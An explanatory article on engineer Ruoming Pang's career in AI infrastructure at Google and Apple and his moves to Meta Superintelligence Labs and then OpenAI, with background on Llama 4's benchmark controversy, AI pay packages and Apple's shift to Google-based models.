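# Ruoming Pang's move from Meta Superintelligence Labs to OpenAI in February 2026

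## Background: Meta's new lab and how its recruits are paid

Ruoming Pang is a computer scientist who builds large AI models and the systems that train them. He led the team behind Apple's AI models until July 2025, when he joined Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), an AI division that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced on 30 June. He oversaw AI infrastructure there for seven months, then left in February 2026 for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Information, a technology publication, first reported the move on 25 February, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. Reuters repeated the report in *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* and said neither company had immediately answered its questions. The Information also reported that OpenAI had courted Pang for months, and Bloomberg reported that his package at Meta was worth more than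 $200 million over several years.

### Why Meta went hiring

Meta became known in AI for Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download and modify. The fourth generation, released in April 2025, ran into trouble almost immediately. In its launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and it converts the votes into a chess-style rating. Meta released a different version of Maverick for download.

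LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that Llama 4's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The site's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned this version to human preferences. heise online pointed out in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, which gave Meta a partial defence. But Meta had not said that the rating belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away.

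The audit *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) added a second complaint. It counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in March 2025 alone, just before the release, and 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. Google, the next most active company, had 10 on the main site. A developer who tests 27 variants can publish only the best score, which will usually overstate that model's ability because the scores are noisy.

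Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, later conceded much of this to the Financial Times. In *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. He said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported in May 2025 that senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team.

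They were frustrated with Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Meta had previewed it in April while it was still training, and claimed that it beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests. According to the Journal's report, summarised in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025), the release then slipped to June and later to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to make the model substantially better. Some staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, according to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*. The Journal did not name its sources for this account. Meta did not comment, and it had never publicly committed to a date.

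By the summer Meta also lacked a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers all had one. Meta had also lost important Llama researchers to competitors, according to Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025). It had the money to compete, and planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, up from $28 billion in 2023.

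### The Scale AI deal and the memo of 30 June

Zuckerberg tried to buy whole companies, including Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the search startup Perplexity. Both turned him down. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced a different kind of deal, with Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang had co-founded in 2016 as a 19-year-old student. Scale hires people to prepare the data used to train AI systems. At first these workers drew boxes around pedestrians in street photos for makers of self-driving cars, and later they helped refine and test language models.

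Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang joined Meta with a small group of colleagues while keeping his seat on Scale's board, according to O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). The price valued Scale at a little over $29 billion. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), which rounds the price up to $15 billion, reports that the stake carries no votes. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta's $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) puts the stake at 40%, but reports from the week of the deal agree on 49%.

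Meta's $14.3 billion paid for nearly half of a working business and a larger supply contract, as well as one executive. Large technology companies had been using such deals for some time to hire a startup's leaders without formally acquiring the company. Microsoft had hired the head of Inflection AI and much of its key staff, and Amazon had done much the same with Adept.

Meta next recruited individual researchers, four of whom left OpenAI together on 27 June, according to unnamed people cited by Gurman and Wagner (2025). Three days later, Zuckerberg announced the new division, MSL, in a staff memo obtained by Fortune (2025). MSL combined Meta's existing model builders, its AI product teams and its long-standing research group, FAIR, with a new lab that would develop the next generation of models, soon known as TBD Lab. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. Nat Friedman,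 a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined him to run products and applied research. Zuckerberg said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", and a month later he defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. The nearer target was to reach the frontier, the level of the best available models, "in the next year or so".

The memo also lists eleven new recruits. Seven had worked on OpenAI's models, two on Google's Gemini and one at Anthropic; the eleventh, Johan Schalkwyk, was a former Google Fellow who had since led work on a voice model. Nearly all the entries are about inventing or refining models, and only the one for Joel Pobar of Anthropic is mainly about the systems that make models run fast. Pang is not on the list, but Zuckerberg promised more arrivals in the coming weeks, and Pang was one of them.

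Zuckerberg explained to investors why Meta was hiring so few people at such high pay during its *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) on 30 July. Hundreds or thousands of engineers can work productively on Instagram or the advertising system, he said, because each of them can test a change without understanding the whole. For research on superintelligence he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". On that view, a company gains far more by adding a few exceptional engineers than by adding average ones. Zuckerberg said he had become "a little bit more convinced" of this belief, but he offered no measurements to support it.

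### Foundation models and the systems that train them

A foundation model is a large model that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Engineers first run an enormous amount of text through it, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training on narrower material turns it into something useful, such as an assistant that answers questions or a tool that writes code. Meta adapted Llama to run its Meta AI assistant in more than 200 countries and territories and to help handle bug reports inside the company. A disappointing foundation model is therefore a problem for every product built on it.

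No single chip could train a large AI model in a reasonable time. Training infrastructure is the software and systems that let thousands of chips train one model together and recover from failures. Engineers divide the model and its data among the chips, which must exchange results after every small step so that they all start the next step from the same updated numbers. One slow chip or congested cable can therefore delay the whole group.

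Breakdowns also become a different kind of problem as a cluster grows. Suppose a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Something then fails about every five hours in a cluster of 10,000 chips, and every half hour in a cluster of 100,000. Suppose too that any failure stops the run, and that engineers must restart it from the last saved copy. If they save every hour, the smaller cluster loses about half an hour of work at each failure, or 5,000 hours of chip time. The larger cluster would get through a full hour without a failure only about one time in seven, so it would spend most of its time redoing lost work. Its engineers have to save more often, keep spare chips ready and find ways for the run to continue when a machine drops out. Methods that work well at one size can be useless at ten times that size, and often the only sure test is to run them at the larger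 size.

This is also why few people have done the job at the largest scale. Only a handful of companies own clusters that big, each does only a few flagship training runs, and a fairly small team looks after each run. Competition also gives the companies good reason to keep what they learn to themselves. An engineer cannot get this experience at a university or on a few rented machines, and Meta was about to need a lot of it. Its Prometheus cluster, due in 2026, would draw more than a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Zuckerberg expected it to be the first in the world of that size. A second cluster, Hyperion, was to grow to five gigawatts over several years.

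### How the pay works

Reports about these recruits usually give one large number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta, a competitor, had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of the year's hiring, puts Meta's packages at up to $300 million over four years. Such figures can combine cash paid upfront with pay promised over several years, which a recruit who leaves early may not receive in full.

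As a simplified example, a company might offer an engineer a salary, $20 in cash on signing, 60 shares worth $1 each over four years, and another 20 shares if the company reaches a target.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headline value | The total a package would be worth if the company paid every instalment and every condition came true | $20 + $60 + $20 = $100, of which the engineer has $20 on the first day |
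| Restricted stock | Shares that a company promises to an employee and hands over later if conditions are met | If the share price halves, the 60 promised shares are worth $30 |
| Vesting | The schedule on which promised shares become the employee's own | 60 shares over four years vest at 15 a year |
| Cliff | A first period, often one year, before which no shares vest | With a one-year cliff, the engineer has no shares after 11 months and 15 after 12 |
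| Repayment clause | A term that requires an employee who leaves early to return a bonus | The engineer quits within a year and pays back the $20 |
| Milestone condition | A term that makes part of the pay depend on reaching a stated target | The company misses its target, and the last 20 shares never arrive |
| Retention grant | Extra shares for an existing employee, vesting later, as a reason to stay | In the second year the company adds 40 shares, vesting at 10 a year |

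What a newspaper would report as a $100 package can pay four different amounts, even if the share price stays at $1 and the retention grant is excluded. An engineer who quits after seven months returns the bonus, has no shares and keeps only the salary. One who quits on the first anniversary leaves with $35. One who stays four full years receives $80, or $100 if the company also reaches its target.

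Contracts can differ on each of these points, and a sought-after recruit can bargain over them. The cliff may be shorter or absent, and a company may pay more of the total in cash. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included large cash bonuses and payment for shares that recruits gave up at their old employers. The share payments inflate the reported value of an offer. An engineer who resigns with 30 unvested shares worth $1 each loses $30. If the new employer pays $30 to replace them, the reported package grows by $30, but the engineer is no richer than before.

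The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, trying to fend off recruiters, sped up vesting for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive because the shares arrive sooner, but it also means that an employee who leaves after a year or two forfeits less.

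## What Pang built at Google and Apple

Pang studied computer science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Southern California, according to Business Today's *From Apple to Meta to OpenAI in 7 months* (2026), and earned a PhD at Princeton in 2006, according to *Ruoming Pang's AI Experience Earns $200 Million Payday*. He worked at Google from July 2006 to August 2021 and then at Apple until July 2025, according to The Org's online career profile, *Ruoming Pang*. Google created Google DeepMind in 2023, two years after he left, by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, though some coverage describes him as having spent 15 years there. He also spent several of his years at Google on a system unrelated to AI.

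### Zanzibar

That system was Zanzibar, which decides whether a user may see or change a particular document, video or calendar. Business Today calls Pang a co-founder of Zanzibar and says he worked on it from 2012 to 2017. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system after more than five years of use, and Pang is the first of the paper's 14 authors.

Hundreds of Google applications, including Drive, Photos and YouTube, rely on Zanzibar for these decisions. It stores each permission as a short statement, such as "user A is a viewer of video X". A permission can name a group instead of a user, and groups can contain other groups, so a single check may involve a long chain of lookups. Search adds to the load because Drive may have to check tens or hundreds of documents before showing one set of results.

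To keep checks fast, Google holds copies of the permissions in more than 30 places around the world. A copy can be a few seconds out of date, which leads to what the engineers call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something confidential to it. If Bob opens the document through a data centre that has Charlie's text but not Alice's change, he can read the text. Google could prevent this by consulting the latest permissions on every request, but then users would often have to wait for messages to travel between continents.

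Zanzibar uses timestamps instead. It keeps the permissions in Spanner, a Google database that gives every change a timestamp and guarantees that a change made in response to an earlier one gets a later timestamp. Alice's removal of Bob gets the timestamp T₀. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service checks with Zanzibar that Charlie may edit, and receives a token containing a later timestamp, T₁, which it stores with the text. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token back, and Zanzibar must use permissions from a time T₂ no earlier than T₁. Since T₀ < T₁ ≤ T₂, those permissions include Bob's removal. Any such T₂ will do, so a nearby copy of the permissions is usually recent enough. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old, which rarely need to leave the region, outnumber the rest by about a hundred to one.

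By 2019 Zanzibar held more than two trillion permission entries, ran on more than 10,000 servers and handled over 10 million requests a second. Pang and colleagues measured response times over a sample week. At the slowest point of that week, half of the ordinary checks took no more than about 3 milliseconds, 95% took no more than about 11, and one in a thousand took longer than 93. Their summary gives a slightly lower figure for 95% of checks, less than 10 milliseconds over three years. They also report availability above 99.999% for those three years, or less than two minutes of worldwide downtime a quarter.

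Thousands of machines had to work as one system even when some were slow or broken. When a database replies too slowly, Zanzibar sends the same request to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. Engineers who run a large training cluster face much the same problem with slow and broken machines.

### Speech recognition and Lingvo

Pang also led speech recognition research at Google Brain. He co-authored papers in 2019 and 2020 on making a recogniser favour words that fit the context and on improving its handling of rare cases. *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021) cites both and thanks him for technical guidance.

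Much of this kind of research at Google ran on Lingvo, a framework of reusable code for building and training models. Google's engineers designed it mainly for translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis, and researchers had produced dozens of papers with it by the time *Lingvo* (Shen, 2019) introduced it to outside developers. The Org credits Pang with co-developing it. He is the 21st author listed on the technical paper by Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), so he was one of dozens of contributors.

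*Ruoming Pang*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 65 conference papers up to 2025, and *Ruoming Pang’s AI Experience Earns $200 Million Payday* credits him with more than 45,000 citations. In both totals, a paper counts as much for its 21st author as for its first.

### AXLearn

Pang's work at Apple is most relevant to his later value to Meta and OpenAI. In late 2021, a few months after he arrived, a small team there began building AXLearn, Apple's own training framework. By 2025 hundreds of developers were using it, with more than 10,000 experiments under development at a time. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan et al., 2025) describes the system. Mark Lee and Chang Lan are the first authors, and Pang is the last and corresponding author. In computer science the last place often goes to the head of the group, which fits his job at the time. The order suggests that he directed the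 project and that others wrote most of the code.

Apple wanted researchers to be able to change a model without rewriting much code. One common change replaces the feed-forward network, a standard part of each layer, with a "mixture of experts," a set of smaller networks of which only a few process any given piece of text. In many frameworks, the code for each part of a model is tied to the code for the larger part that contains it, so an engineer who changes one part also has to write a new version of every part that contains it. Lee and colleagues found that switching to a mixture of experts took more than 200 lines of code in one model built with DeepSpeed, a rival framework. A company with 20 versions of its model would have to repeat the work for each, or about 4,000 lines in all.

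AXLearn gives every part its own settings. A layer depends only on the input and output sizes of the parts inside it, so an engineer can replace one part with another with the same sizes. The settings form a tree, with the training job at the top, the model and the data below it, and the layers further down. About ten lines of code can replace every feed-forward network in the tree. Apple used the same ten lines in more than 1,000 experiments.

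Lee and colleagues also express the difference as a growth rate. If a system has N modules and a new feature comes in M variants, the number of existing lines to change grows in proportion to N × M in most of the frameworks they studied but stays constant in AXLearn. They devised this measure themselves, and AXLearn's advantage is smaller against some competitors. They estimate that the mixture-of-experts change would take 20 lines in Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 5 in Google's Praxis.

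Engineers then have to decide how to split the work across chips. The simplest method, data parallelism, gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. If the model is too big for one chip, engineers can also spread its numbers over many chips, divide the arithmetic within a layer, or put different layers on different chips. An AXLearn user selects a combination of these methods in the settings. XLA, a compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chips, works out what the chips must send one another.

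*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Apple trained a model on 8,192 of Google's TPU chips, arranged in eight groups of 1,024. Connections within a group were orders of magnitude faster than connections between groups, so Apple divided the model only within groups and used data parallelism between them. The groups had to exchange updates over the slow links, but not pieces of every layer.

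Before starting such a run, an engineer can compile the whole job on a single ordinary computer to see whether it would run out of memory. This saved a lot of chip time. The team had found that jobs with preventable errors or low utilisation were using a significant part of Apple's limited supply of TPUs.

Apple also wanted to avoid depending on one chip supplier, since any supplier can run short or raise its prices. AXLearn runs on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. It uses a set of rules to adjust its settings for each type of chip, and hand-tuned code for some operations where the compiler's output is too slow. Lee and colleagues compared it with other frameworks on identical hardware. For some of their tests, the table shows the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic rate that was used for training.

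| Model and chips | AXLearn | Best other framework tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, 256 Nvidia H100s | 54.2% | MaxText, 54.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, 512 Nvidia H100s | 40.0% | Megatron-LM, 47.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, 512 Nvidia B200s | 19.2% | Megatron-LM, 20.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, Google TPU v5p | 68.0% | MaxText, 64.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, 1,024 Amazon Trainium2s | 25.0% | None supported this chip |

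AXLearn did best on Google's chips. On the same Nvidia hardware, Megatron-LM, which runs only on GPUs, processed about 18% more text per second than AXLearn with the larger Llama model. Lee and colleagues accept this gap in exchange for supporting several kinds of chip. When they trained a 150-billion-parameter model with AXLearn on 32,768 chips instead of 8,192, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed in use fell only from 40.6% to 37.6%.

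Failures are frequent at that size. AXLearn watches for machines that slow down or stop working, and can restart them or alert an engineer. It saves copies of the model while training continues. Apple also keeps spare groups of chips in the same cluster. These do low-priority work until a group in the main job breaks down, and then one of them replaces it. The new group can copy the current state of the model from a healthy group over the fast network instead of fetching it from distant storage.

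In one failure on 32,768 TPUs, AXLearn replaced the broken hardware within 4 minutes and restored the model 9 minutes later. Including the work done since the last saved copy, Apple lost 21 minutes of training, or about 11,500 hours of chip time. Lee and colleagues chose to present this one incident, and others may have gone worse. But Apple (2025) also reports that 93% of the output was good over a whole run on 8,192 chips, despite interruptions.

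Apple released AXLearn under an open-source licence, so a competitor could get the code for free. The experience behind it would have been harder to acquire. Lee and colleagues describe faults on rented clusters, including silently corrupted data and broken links between chips, and they needed close help from Google, Amazon and Nvidia to track many of them down. Meta would need that kind of experience for its Prometheus and Hyperion clusters.

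### Apple's foundation models

Apple used AXLearn to train the language models behind Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it announced for its phones and computers in 2024. Apple's 2024 report lists Pang as "overall lead" for the foundation models, with Tom Gunter leading the main stage of training, Zirui Wang the later stages and Chong Wang the work on running the models efficiently. Pang oversaw roughly 100 people, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg poaches top Apple AI exec for Meta’s 'superintelligence' team*. KrASIA's *Trapped by silence* reports that in early 2025 he recruited a longtime collaborator from Google named Chen, evidently Zhifeng Chen, who had co-authored the Zanzibar and Lingvo papers.

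The 2024 report covers two models. One has about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and runs on the user's device. The other runs on Apple's servers, and Apple says only that it is larger. Apple trained the server model on 6.3 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in the main stage of training.

A phone's limited memory shaped most of the choices in the smaller model. Apple began with a 6.4-billion-parameter model, cut away parts of it, and trained what was left partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model. It then compressed the model from 16 bits per parameter to an average of 3.7, shrinking it from about 5.5 gigabytes to 1.3. Compression made the answers worse, so Apple trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to recover most of the lost quality. Other adapters, typically tens of megabytes each, specialise the same model for tasks such as summarising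 email, and the device can swap them as needed.

In 2025, Apple compressed the device model further, to 2 bits per parameter, which lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple also reduced the memory the model needs to store intermediate results for text it has already processed. The last 37.5% of the layers reuse results from earlier layers, which cut this memory by 37.5% and shortened the wait for the first word of an answer by about as much.

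The 2025 server model used a new design called Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts. When engineers divide each layer of an ordinary model among several chips, the chips have to synchronise twice per layer. Apple split the model into smaller "tracks" that work independently and synchronise only once every few layers. If they synchronised every four layers, a 48-layer model would need 12 synchronisations instead of 96, a cut of 87.5%. Apple also rebuilt its system for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scores given to its answers. In the new system, some machines produced answers while others updated the model. Apple reports similar results to its older system with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less computing time.

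The 2025 report lists its hundreds of contributors, including Pang, in random order without identifying any leads. He still headed the team, but the list doesn't show which of these ideas were his.

Apple's models were not among the best of their time. In Apple's own tests, the 2025 server model scored 80.2 on MMLU, against 85.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. Llama 4 Scout, a model of comparable size from the family that had disappointed Meta, scored 84.9. Human graders on the whole preferred Apple's text answers to Scout's, though not to GPT-4o's. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes outside tests of Apple's server model. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. Its scores were closer to Apple's when the prompts gave no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Apple had not explained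 how it prompted the model, so the testers could not reproduce its method exactly.

Pang's record of building and running large systems, first at Google and then with AXLearn, therefore explains why Meta hired him better than the test scores of Apple's models do. It also matches the infrastructure job Meta gave him.

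## The move from Apple to Meta in July 2025

Bloomberg reported on 7 July 2025 that Pang was leaving Apple for Meta, in Gurman's (2025) *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree*. Gurman's sources would not be named because the companies had not announced the move. He called Pang's departure the most significant from Apple's AI ranks since the company began work on Apple Intelligence. Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg but confirmed the hire the same day, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the pay package was worth more than $200 million. Apple did not try to match it. The sum reportedly exceeded the pay of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*.

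Gurman put the team Pang left behind at roughly 100 people, most of whom reported directly to him. KrASIA's translation of an article from the Chinese technology publication 36Kr gives a lower count of about 80 engineers, and a later Bloomberg story carried by The Japan Times (2025) gives "several dozen". The counts may differ partly because some include only researchers and others include all engineers. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that Pang "took about 100 engineers with him", which looks like a misreading of the team's size. Press reports name about ten people who left the team around the time he did or in the following months, and only half of them went to Meta.

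### The reported motives

None of these accounts quotes Pang on why he left. Reporters have suggested he left because of money, Apple's interest in other companies' models, and its limits on publishing. In each case, their sources for what happened inside Apple are unnamed.

Money is the most obvious explanation. Gurman reported that Meta was offering top engineers significantly more than Apple paid for similar work. Apple seems to have seen pay as a problem too, since it told the remaining members of the team that it was "reevaluating" their pay, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t*, which summarises a report by The Information. But Meta's money cannot be the whole reason people were leaving, because Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, had left in June for another AI company and joined Meta only afterwards.

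Much of the discontent concerned Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple had announced a much-improved version in 2024, and early in 2025 Pang's team believed it could have a language model ready for the new Siri by April. AppleInsider, also drawing on The Information, describes a meeting where the team showed a Siri that could hold a conversation and complete tasks. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, was silent at first but by the end was calling it the "future of the company", according to one source. In March Apple postponed the new Siri to 2026 without consulting Pang's team or telling it what was wrong.

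Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later gave staff a technical reason, according to a separate AppleInsider article. He said Apple had tried to attach language models to the existing Siri systems, but "that approach wasn't going to get us to Apple quality", so it would have to rebuild the assistant from end to end. On this account, the problem was how Apple had combined old and new software, and the models themselves may have been good enough.

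That spring, Cook moved Siri from Giannandrea to Federighi and Mike Rockwell, who had helped create the Vision Pro headset. Pang's team stayed under Giannandrea. Its members heard that the change was about Siri, not their models, but the new Siri leadership then began to look elsewhere for a model. Federighi approved the use of outside open-source models, according to MacStories' *How Could Apple Use Open-Source AI Models?*, and by June Apple was considering OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers. Gurman reported that these discussions had hurt morale on Pang's team and that several engineers were telling colleagues they planned to leave. Apple was still developing a version of Siri on Pang's models, so the team did not yet know whether Apple would use its work.

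This is the only one of the three explanations that a named source has since partly confirmed. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's. The announcement shows that the team had good reason to worry about being replaced, but not that this worry made Pang leave.

The third explanation is secrecy. According to KrASIA, Apple let the team reveal nothing until the technology was in a shipped product, and Pang left disappointed after Federighi's division refused a last request to share the team's results. One unnamed source claimed that Federighi would rather people thought Apple was bad at AI than thought it built bad AI services. KrASIA dates the last request to 12 July, "just before his departure", but Bloomberg had reported that departure five days earlier. KrASIA also wrongly describes the $200 million as annual pay. These errors are a reason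 for caution about the details of its account.

The Information reported a narrower version, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Early in 2025 the team wanted to release several models as open source, so that outside researchers could see its progress and help improve them. Federighi refused in an email to Pang, writing that other companies had already released plenty of such models. A release would have shown that Apple's models performed worse than some from Alibaba and Google. The two people said Federighi was more concerned that the public would see how much the models deteriorated when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone, and would conclude that Apple was making too many compromises.

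In both accounts, Pang asked and Federighi said no. KrASIA's broader claim, that nothing could be released before a product was, is too strong. Apple released AXLearn as open source and published long technical reports on its models in 2024 and 2025. Those reports covered models that Apple was already shipping or about to ship, so they are compatible with a rule against publishing anything else. They also didn't let outsiders download the models and test them. KrASIA's sources say the team had trained much larger models, with hundreds of billions of parameters and abilities close to those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, but nobody outside Apple could check this because the models weren't released.

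AppleInsider cautions that employees who talk to reporters may be those with a grievance, while contented colleagues keep quiet. Even so, the explanations are consistent with each other. Meta made its offer after Apple had refused to release Pang's models and while it was considering replacing them in its most prominent AI product. He might have turned down the same money a year earlier, or accepted less.

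### Who took over and who else left

Zhifeng Chen, whom Pang had recruited earlier that year, took over the team. Apple added a layer of managers between Chen and the engineers, who had mostly reported directly to Pang.

Within about two weeks of hiring Pang, Meta also hired two of the people who had worked most closely with him. The Decoder's *Meta is luring more top AI researchers from Apple with million-dollar deals* (2025) reported on 18 July that Gunter and Mark Lee were joining MSL. Lee, the first author of the AXLearn paper, had been Pang's first major hire at Apple, and Gunter had led the main training of Apple's 2024 models. Bowen Zhang, who worked on models that handle images as well as text, followed at the end of the month, according to The Star's *Apple loses fourth AI Researcher in a month to Meta’s superintelligence team* (2025).

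Later departures were more scattered. Apple World Today's *The exodus from Apple’s artificial intelligence team continues* lists three people who went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports four more departures.

| Member of the foundation models team | Destination | Reported |
|---|---|---|
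| Tom Gunter | Another AI company, then Meta | June and July 2025 |
| Mark Lee | Meta | July 2025 |
| Bowen Zhang | Meta | July 2025 |
| John Peebles | OpenAI | Autumn 2025 |
| Nan Du | OpenAI | Autumn 2025 |
| Zhao Meng | Anthropic | Autumn 2025 |
| Haoxuan You | Meta | Early 2026 |
| Bailin Wang | Meta, to work on recommendations | Early 2026 |
| Zirui Wang | Google DeepMind | Early 2026 |
| Yinfei Yang | A new company of his or her own | Early 2026 |

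Ten people would be a tenth of the team by Gurman's count, or a quarter by AppleInsider's, which put the team at only 40 researchers in 2024. The list includes only moves reported in the press, so the true number is probably higher. Yet some of this movement was ordinary for the field. KrASIA reports that Zirui Wang had already left Apple once, in 2024, to work on the Grok model at Elon Musk's xAI, and then returned. AppleInsider also points out that departures are much easier to notice than new hires, and that nobody has shown whether Apple's losses exceeded the usual turnover in Silicon Valley.

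Apple also lost AI staff from outside Pang's old team. Jian Zhang, its lead AI researcher for robotics, went to Meta. Ke Yang also joined Meta, weeks after Apple had put him in charge of the group adding web search to Siri, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025). Stuart Bowers, a senior Siri executive, left for Google DeepMind. By early 2026 Apple had lost well over a dozen AI researchers in six months, and The Star attributes many of the exits to anger at Apple's decision to rely on Google.

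### New leadership and the deal with Google

On 1 December 2025 Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya, who had spent 16 years at Google and then worked briefly at Microsoft, became vice president of AI and took charge of the foundation models. He reported to Federighi, the executive who had refused Pang's request. Chen continued to lead the team and reported to Subramanya. Daphne Luong, Pang's former manager, stayed at Apple but lost her operational duties.

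Six weeks later Apple settled the question that had troubled the team in June by deciding to base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, under a multiyear collaboration. According to the joint statement published by Google (2026), Apple had found after "careful evaluation" that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation". The companies did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeats the outlet's earlier report of a price of about $1 billion a year. One year's payment would be about five times the total that Meta had reportedly promised Pang over several years.

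MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026) reports that Federighi expected an outside model to let Apple ship the delayed Siri in 2026. In June Apple presented the result, five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device, and the larger of these has 20 billion parameters, far too many for a phone's working memory. Apple keeps the full model in slower flash storage and loads only the parts relevant to each request, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at a time. The other three run on servers, the top one on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

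Apple's graders compared the new standard server model with the 2025 version, the last that Pang's team produced under him. They preferred the new model's text answers on 64.7% of prompts and the old model's on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Apple ran these tests itself, but the new server model's margin is very wide.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from Google. According to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Federighi has said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys. That is consistent with the January statement if Apple started from Google's technology and trained its own versions. All five models grew out of what Apple calls a "common initial foundation", but Apple did not specify in its announcement who built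 which part of it. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied the 20-billion-parameter model on a Mac in October and found Apple's public description so short that he had to work out most of the rest by watching the computer run.

Apple's team survived with a smaller role in a joint effort, and its researchers still contributed a good deal. They developed the method for loading only part of the larger device model. The standard server model uses a refined version of Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, the design Apple introduced while Pang was in charge.

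Unrest among Apple's senior leaders continued after the new models arrived. John Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive in September 2026. Levytam (2026) reports in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* that by November Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan, and that Rockwell was considering his future. Apple also cut jobs in the Siri group that month. The cuts affected people who maintained the older systems and spared those working on the rebuilt assistant, according to *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure* (Levytam, 2026).

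### How much his exit changed at Apple

Pang's exit was probably more a result of Apple's difficulties than a cause of them. Apple entered generative AI about two years after ChatGPT appeared. Before Pang left, it had already delayed Siri, stripped Giannandrea of several teams and begun talking to outside suppliers. In a staff meeting that spring, Robby Walker, who had run Siri under Giannandrea, called the situation "ugly" and "embarrassing", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune.

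The best argument that Pang's exit mattered is the timing of the Google deal. In July 2025 Apple was still developing a Siri on its own models while exploring alternatives. Google emerged as a possible supplier only in August, according to Engadget's *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (2026), and by then Pang, Gunter, Lee and Zhang had all left Apple. An executive choosing between the two plans that month could reasonably have doubted that the depleted team would deliver. Apple would have had little reason to admit such doubts in a joint statement with its new supplier.

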